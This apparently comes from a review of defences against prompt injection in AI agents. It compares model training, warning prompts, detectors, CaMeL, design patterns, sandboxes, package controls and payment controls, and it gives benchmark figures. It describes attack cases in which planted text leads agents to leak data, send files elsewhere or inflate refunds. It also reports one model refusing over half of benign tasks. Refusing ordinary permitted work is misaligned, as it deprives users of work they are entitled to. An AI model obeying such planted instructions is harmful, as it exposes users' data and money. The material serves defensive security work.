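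Nasr and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a determined attacker can get past defences that look nearly perfect in fixed tests. The results show what skilled researchers could achieve against particular defences in 2025, so neither their 90% nor the review's 85% measures how likely a coding agent is to obey a planted instruction it happens to read.

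## Evidence on defences

Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Planted text harms a user only if the agent reads it, obeys it, can reach something valuable, can send data out or make a payment, and is not stopped by a check. Training and detectors make it less likely that the agent reads or obeys the text. Sandboxes, package controls and payment limits do not depend on how the model interprets the text, so they can still work after an attack has fooled the model.

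### Trained resistance and written warnings

Developers train models to continue the user's task when fetched text contains a planted instruction. Newer models have clearly improved on fixed tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases on each of five models with no added defence. GPT-4.1 obeyed the planted instruction in 36.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

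Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks, so it may refuse less often elsewhere.

Trained resistance can also weaken when the tasks change. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 1.9% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark but 9.0% on a newer one. The share of tasks it completed fell from about 80% to 53.4%. Some of the newer tasks require an agent to follow legitimate instructions that it finds while working, and a model that has learned to ignore instructions in fetched text may ignore those too.

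A company that cannot retrain a model can add a warning to the model's standing instructions. *SkillShield* tested a security guide of up to 10,000 characters, which a language model wrote after studying known attacks. The guide was available to the agent throughout its work. Across six models, it cut the share of harmful commands that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. With the guide, agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds.

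*SkillShield* is weak evidence about prompt injection, because the harmful requests in its experiments came from the user, and it makes no claim about instructions planted in project files. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the guide or check whether agents still finished ordinary jobs. Some of the improvement came from agents that tried to do harm and failed. With one version of the guide, the open model GPT-oss-120B refused 0.1% of harmful requests, but only 7.4% of the attacks succeeded.

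Shorter warnings have modest effects. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested two on five models in 90 office, programming and marketplace cases. Marking fetched text as data lowered the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.6%, and repeating the user's request after every tool result lowered it to 10.4%. Neither reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed.

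The benefit also varies by model. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a defence that halves attack success on Claude Haiku may do nothing for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. In financial tasks, no prompting-based defence removed the risk entirely.

### Detectors and rare attacks

A detector examines text before or soon after the agent reads it, and flags or removes anything suspicious. If the detector catches a planted instruction beforehand, the agent never reads it.

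When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose an agent opens 100,000 pages, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector will flag about 10 malicious pages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless page in 10,000.

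Planted text is rarer on the real web than in this example. Khodayari and colleagues found it on about one page in 124,000, and most of it was not meant to steal anything. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,240 false alarms for each page with planted text.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how it is handled. A person who has to review 1,010 warnings will soon stop reading them, but if software removes the suspicious passage automatically, a false alarm only deprives the agent of some harmless text. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that does this, the detection part of a system called DRIFT. It lowered the attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and agents still completed 98.0% of ordinary tasks. In the two models the researchers examined closely, the defence removed legitimate material in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs. Detectors can therefore be useful despite the base-rate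 problem, which is a reason to avoid sending every alarm to a person.

The 99% in the example is optimistic, since attackers can reword their text until the detector misses it. Detectors also miss attacks that contain no obvious instruction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a company asks its agent to settle a buyer's complaint, using the order record to decide the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives a false reason for paying $1,074.99. Attacks in which the buyer told the agent what to pay succeeded 2.4% of the time against DRIFT's detector. Attacks in which the buyer made a false statement about the facts, such as what refund had been authorised, succeeded 12.1% of the time. The false product claims in the AP2 experiments worked the same way.

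Two detectors that stop the same number of attacks can differ greatly in how much ordinary work they disrupt. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two detectors each let through 7.5% of attacks, compared with 17.5% for an undefended agent. Agents completed 40% of their tasks with the first, a classifier based on the DeBERTa model, and 90% with the second, a research method that shares its name with the security firm PromptArmor. A third detector, MELON, let through 20% of attacks, which is more than the undefended agent did. However, the percentages are consistent with only 40 cases, so that difference may be a single case.

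### Separating the plan from the text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, allows for the possibility that a model will obey whatever it reads. It keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools. Suppose a user asks, "Send my sister the photo album she asked for in her last email, at the address she gives there." CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

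1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the album's name and the address, gets the album and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program step by step, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the album's name and the address in a fixed format.
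4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the email. Anything the program derives from them inherits the label.
5. Before sending the album, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow addresses the user already knows and require the user's approval for any other.

An instruction planted in the email cannot add a payment, because the planning model wrote the program before the second model read the email. But it can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the sister's. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the two-model arrangement he proposed in 2023 had this weakness. The DeepMind researchers pointed it out and added the labels and the policy check to address it.

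The same separation makes CaMeL poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. A coding agent, for example, chooses a package after reading several manuals, and decides how to fix a program after seeing the error message. CaMeL has to write a program in advance that covers every possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to committing to a plan too early.

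Estimates of CaMeL's effect on task completion vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% of AgentDojo tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Zhang and colleagues got a far worse result, as the table shows.

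| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks fetched text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, detection only | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
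| Progent | Limits tools and their inputs by rules that a model writes | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or unsuspicious text supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading, and tracks where values come from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in this test, but agents using it finished fewer than one task in seven. The policies probably explain part of the difference from Peters-Gill and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off, so their version of CaMeL protected the plan but not the values in it. The kind of task also matters, since many of Zhang and colleagues' cases needed values that the agent could learn only by reading. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL again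 had the lowest attack success rate (2.5%) but completed only 27.5% of tasks.

The table also shows that restricting which tools an agent may use helps little when the attacker wants it to misuse a tool the task requires. For example, an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, Progent and the complete version of DRIFT blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful actions that agents attempted. The researchers suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it, so a refund amount would have to come from the order record.

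CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as with no defence. Agents that operate a computer through the screen need very long plans under CaMeL, because the planning model has to allow for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for a set of 17 such tasks, or $11.57 with an extra check on the structure of the page. Most people would pay that for security, so failed tasks are the more serious drawback.

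CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent looked up job applicants in a database, another wrote a summary, and a third sent it to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. But the summary included text that an attacker had planted in the database, and the third agent treated the whole message it received as a request from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. On their benchmark for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channel.

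CaMeL's policies also have gaps. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the interpreter applies them to one tool call at a time, while the program is running. It may reject a plan only after the agent has done most of the work, and a rule such as "close every ticket you open" is hard to express. Their extension checks the whole program before any tool runs. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells its user. A planted instruction could appear in a summary, and the user might follow it.

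### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent that follows it:

- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
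- **Plan then execute:** The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted, though the text can still affect details such as the body of an email.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can lie about itself but can't affect the others.
- **Dual LLM:** One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools.
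- **Code then execute:** The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** The software removes text, such as the user's original message, once the agent no longer needs it.

Restricting the reading model to a short list of answers limits how much information an attacker can pass on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) puts the limit at log₂ n bits for a choice among n categories. Eight categories allow three bits, which is enough to misfile an email but not to name a new recipient.

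Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to a coding agent that reads documentation and installs packages. Asking the user to confirm each installation is tiresome and easy to get around. A hijacked agent can write code that needs a malicious package, and the user may install the package when the code doesn't run. In their safest design, a model without tools turns each manual into a strictly formatted list of functions (with names of no more than 30 characters, for example), and the coding agent sees only that list. This will probably remove planted instructions, along with the explanations and examples that make a manual useful.

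Beurer-Kellner and colleagues developed the patterns by reasoning about designs and did not measure how well they work. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and they recommend agents that do one kind of job. This advice is sound for a company building a booking assistant, but less helpful to someone who bought a general coding agent because it can do many kinds of job.

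Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guide. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers payments better. A signed-in bank account counts as a sensitive system and a transfer counts as a change, so an agent that can make payments from the account while reading strangers' web pages has all three properties, even if it never sends out a file.

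An ordinary coding agent on a home computer also has all three, since it reads manuals, can open the owner's files, and runs commands with internet access. Meta's example of a coding agent avoids this by filtering out material from untrusted authors, which is practical inside a large company but would rule out most public packages. Meta also says the rule alone is not sufficient, since a user may approve a warning without reading it.

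### Limits on what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do when it follows injected instructions. If the sandbox contains only the project's files, the agent cannot read tax returns or family photographs, whatever instructions the manual contains. Code in a malicious package cannot read them either, as long as it also runs inside the sandbox. Using a sandbox is inconvenient because the user has to decide in advance what the agent needs.

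A network allowlist, a list of sites the agent may contact, makes it harder to send data out. It fails when an attacker can receive data at a permitted site, as in PromptArmor's test of Cowork. Tallam and Miller make the same point about sandboxes in general. If the sandbox allows email, an agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

Separate accounts keep valuable things out of the agent's reach. The user can give the agent its own login on the computer and a browser profile that is not signed in to a bank or shop. Narrowing the agent's permissions is better still. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. For example, a key that can only read one folder is safer than one that can also delete files and add users.

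The agent often doesn't need to see the credential. A trusted program outside the agent's control can add it to an approved request as the request leaves. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents found fake keys and sent them to a server, which they could not have done if the keys had been out of reach. The agent can still misuse a service it is allowed to call, but the attacker cannot steal the credential and use it later.

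*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) extends this idea to private data. When the agent opens an invoice, for example, a gateway stores the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent can use the number to request that the invoice be sent, but only a separate program can retrieve and send it.

On AgentDojo, this design reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. On AgentLeak, which tests for leaks of private data, it reduced the share of cases in which private information appeared in the agent's answers or internal messages from 94.0% to 3.2%. Another defence, Faramesh, stopped every attack on a third benchmark. On AgentLeak, however, agents using it leaked private data as often as agents with no defence, so blocking harmful actions evidently does not keep data private once the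 agent has read it.

Ma and Schmid used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. With a current model, the defence might lose fewer tasks, and fewer attacks would probably succeed even without it. The protection depends on labelling private data correctly and sending every request through the gateway. The summaries release some information by design.

Photographs and recordings are easier to protect than email because an agent seldom needs the whole collection. The user can copy a few pictures into the project for testing and keep the rest elsewhere. If a job requires the full folder, read-only access for the length of that job prevents the agent from deleting files but not from copying them, so the agent should have no network access until the user revokes its access to the folder.

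### Package controls

Most package controls address malicious code. npm now blocks unapproved install scripts by default, which prevents theft during installation but not when someone later uses the package. The default causes little disruption because few packages need an install script.

Pinning a version keeps a project on one exact release until someone changes it. A project pinned to the previous version of Cline would not have picked up the unauthorised one. Pinning does not protect someone who installs a malicious package for the first time, and it can leave a project on an old release with known flaws.

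A waiting period excludes very new releases. Cline's unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided it. A three-day wait would have made little difference with codexui-android, which sent out login tokens for about a month before anyone reported it. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions. Waiting works only because other people or scanners examine the package in the meantime.

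A provenance record identifies the source code and automated build that produced a release. It can reveal that someone published a package from elsewhere with a stolen token. It could also have helped detect the malicious code in codexui-android, which the author put in the npm version but not in the public source. But it shows only where a package came from, so a criminal can publish malware with an accurate record.

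The systems that establish a package's origin can also have flaws. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in npm's Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's automated build publish a package without a stored password. Trusted Publishing identified a project's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, and a name can pass to someone else. The firm Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

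Reviewing every installation by hand is hardly realistic. Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines, not counting dependencies. At the higher rate, a developer would have to review about 16 packages every working day.

None of these controls stops an agent from obeying an instruction in a manual. Pinning freezes the text inside a package, so an attacker can't later add an instruction to the pinned copy. But it doesn't freeze a web page that the agent reads on the package's instructions. AIR used such a page to change its skill after people had installed it. A waiting period helps against planted text only if someone is looking for it. Protection from both malicious code and malicious text requires combining package controls with limits on what the agent can access.

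### Payment controls

An agent can lose its user's money by revealing card details that a thief uses later, or by making a bad payment itself.

Card tokens, which stand in for the real card number, protect against the theft of card details. A single-use token stops working after the first payment, and a merchant-bound token works only at one shop, so a thief gains little by copying either. But neither kind prevents the agent from buying the wrong thing. If the user asks for a lamp and the shop's text leads the agent to choose a worse one, the payment still goes through.

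A spending cap limits the loss from a bad payment if the bank or wallet enforces it, as with the recorded maximum in AP2. The bank or wallet also has to reserve the money as it approves each payment. Otherwise, two €40 payments arriving together could both pass a €50 cap.

Syed, Khan and Akrama built such a check for cryptocurrency exchanges (*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, 2026). Their program kept spending within a budget of 100 units in all 20 trials, each with 64 simultaneous attempts to spend. When the researchers compromised the part that confirms what the customer wants, malicious payments went through, but only up to the budget. A cap must also cover a long enough period, because a limit that resets every hour allows large losses over a day.

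European payment rules offer a model for approvals. Syed and colleagues describe a requirement called dynamic linking, set by the technical standards under PSD2, the EU's payment services law. The code that approves a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. If a customer approves a €30 payment to a lamp shop, nobody can use that approval to take €69 or to pay another shop.

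Dynamic linking ensures that the payment matches what the customer approved, but the customer may have approved the wrong thing. If the agent asks for €69 from the start and the customer agrees without looking, the code is still valid. The rule also doesn't cover what the customer is buying. AP2's signed mandates also cover the contents of the cart, and the A-VIP defence compares the cart with the shop's listing.

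*SecureClaw* applies the same principle to any action with outside effects. The gateway computes a fingerprint of the complete request, including the recipient and the item, using a secret key that the agent does not have. The program that executes the request computes the fingerprint again and proceeds only if the two match. An agent approved to email an invoice to an accountant therefore cannot use that approval to send it to someone else.

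Requiring a person's approval protects them only if the agent cannot give that approval itself and the person can see what they are really approving. Syed and colleagues describe the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in which thieves altered the web page that staff used to approve transfers. Staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, but their approval gave the thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves took more than $1.4 billion.

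Approval requests are less useful when they are frequent. Willison describes users who receive so many that they say yes to everything. A home user could let the agent make small purchases from familiar shops without approval, up to a cap, and review only new payees and larger sums. They would then get few enough requests to read each one.

### The photo project with defences in place

The table shows how each defence would affect three possible losses in the photo project, where the coding agent runs on a computer that also has the family pictures and a browser signed in to a payment account.

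| Defence | Package code steals the pictures | Planted text makes the agent send the pictures | Planted text makes the agent transfer money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant model and detector | No effect | Less likely | Less likely |
| Install scripts blocked | Prevented during installation only | No effect | No effect |
| Waiting period and provenance check | Less likely | Little effect | Little effect |
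| Sandbox with the project and a few copied pictures | Only the copies can leak | Only the copies can leak | Prevented if the agent cannot use the signed-in browser |
| Network allowlist | Prevented unless the attacker can use a permitted site | Prevented unless the attacker can use a permitted site | Prevented if the payment site is not on the list |
| Browser signed out of the payment account | No effect | No effect | Prevented |
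| Spending cap | No effect | No effect | Loss limited to the cap |
| Approval of the exact amount and payee | No effect | No effect | Prevented if the owner notices and refuses |

The easiest protection is to sign out of the payment account, because sorting photographs doesn't require one. The sandbox takes a little more effort but protects nearly the whole collection from both the agent and the package while the agent is working. Model training and detectors still help, particularly if the owner has set up the sandbox badly, but the owner doesn't need to rely on them here.

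The sandbox no longer protects the pictures if the owner runs the finished program outside it. The library's code can then open every picture with the owner's permissions, and could send them to an attacker even though the agent did nothing wrong. The program needs the whole collection to sort it by date, but it doesn't need the internet, so running it without network access would keep a malicious library from sending the pictures out.
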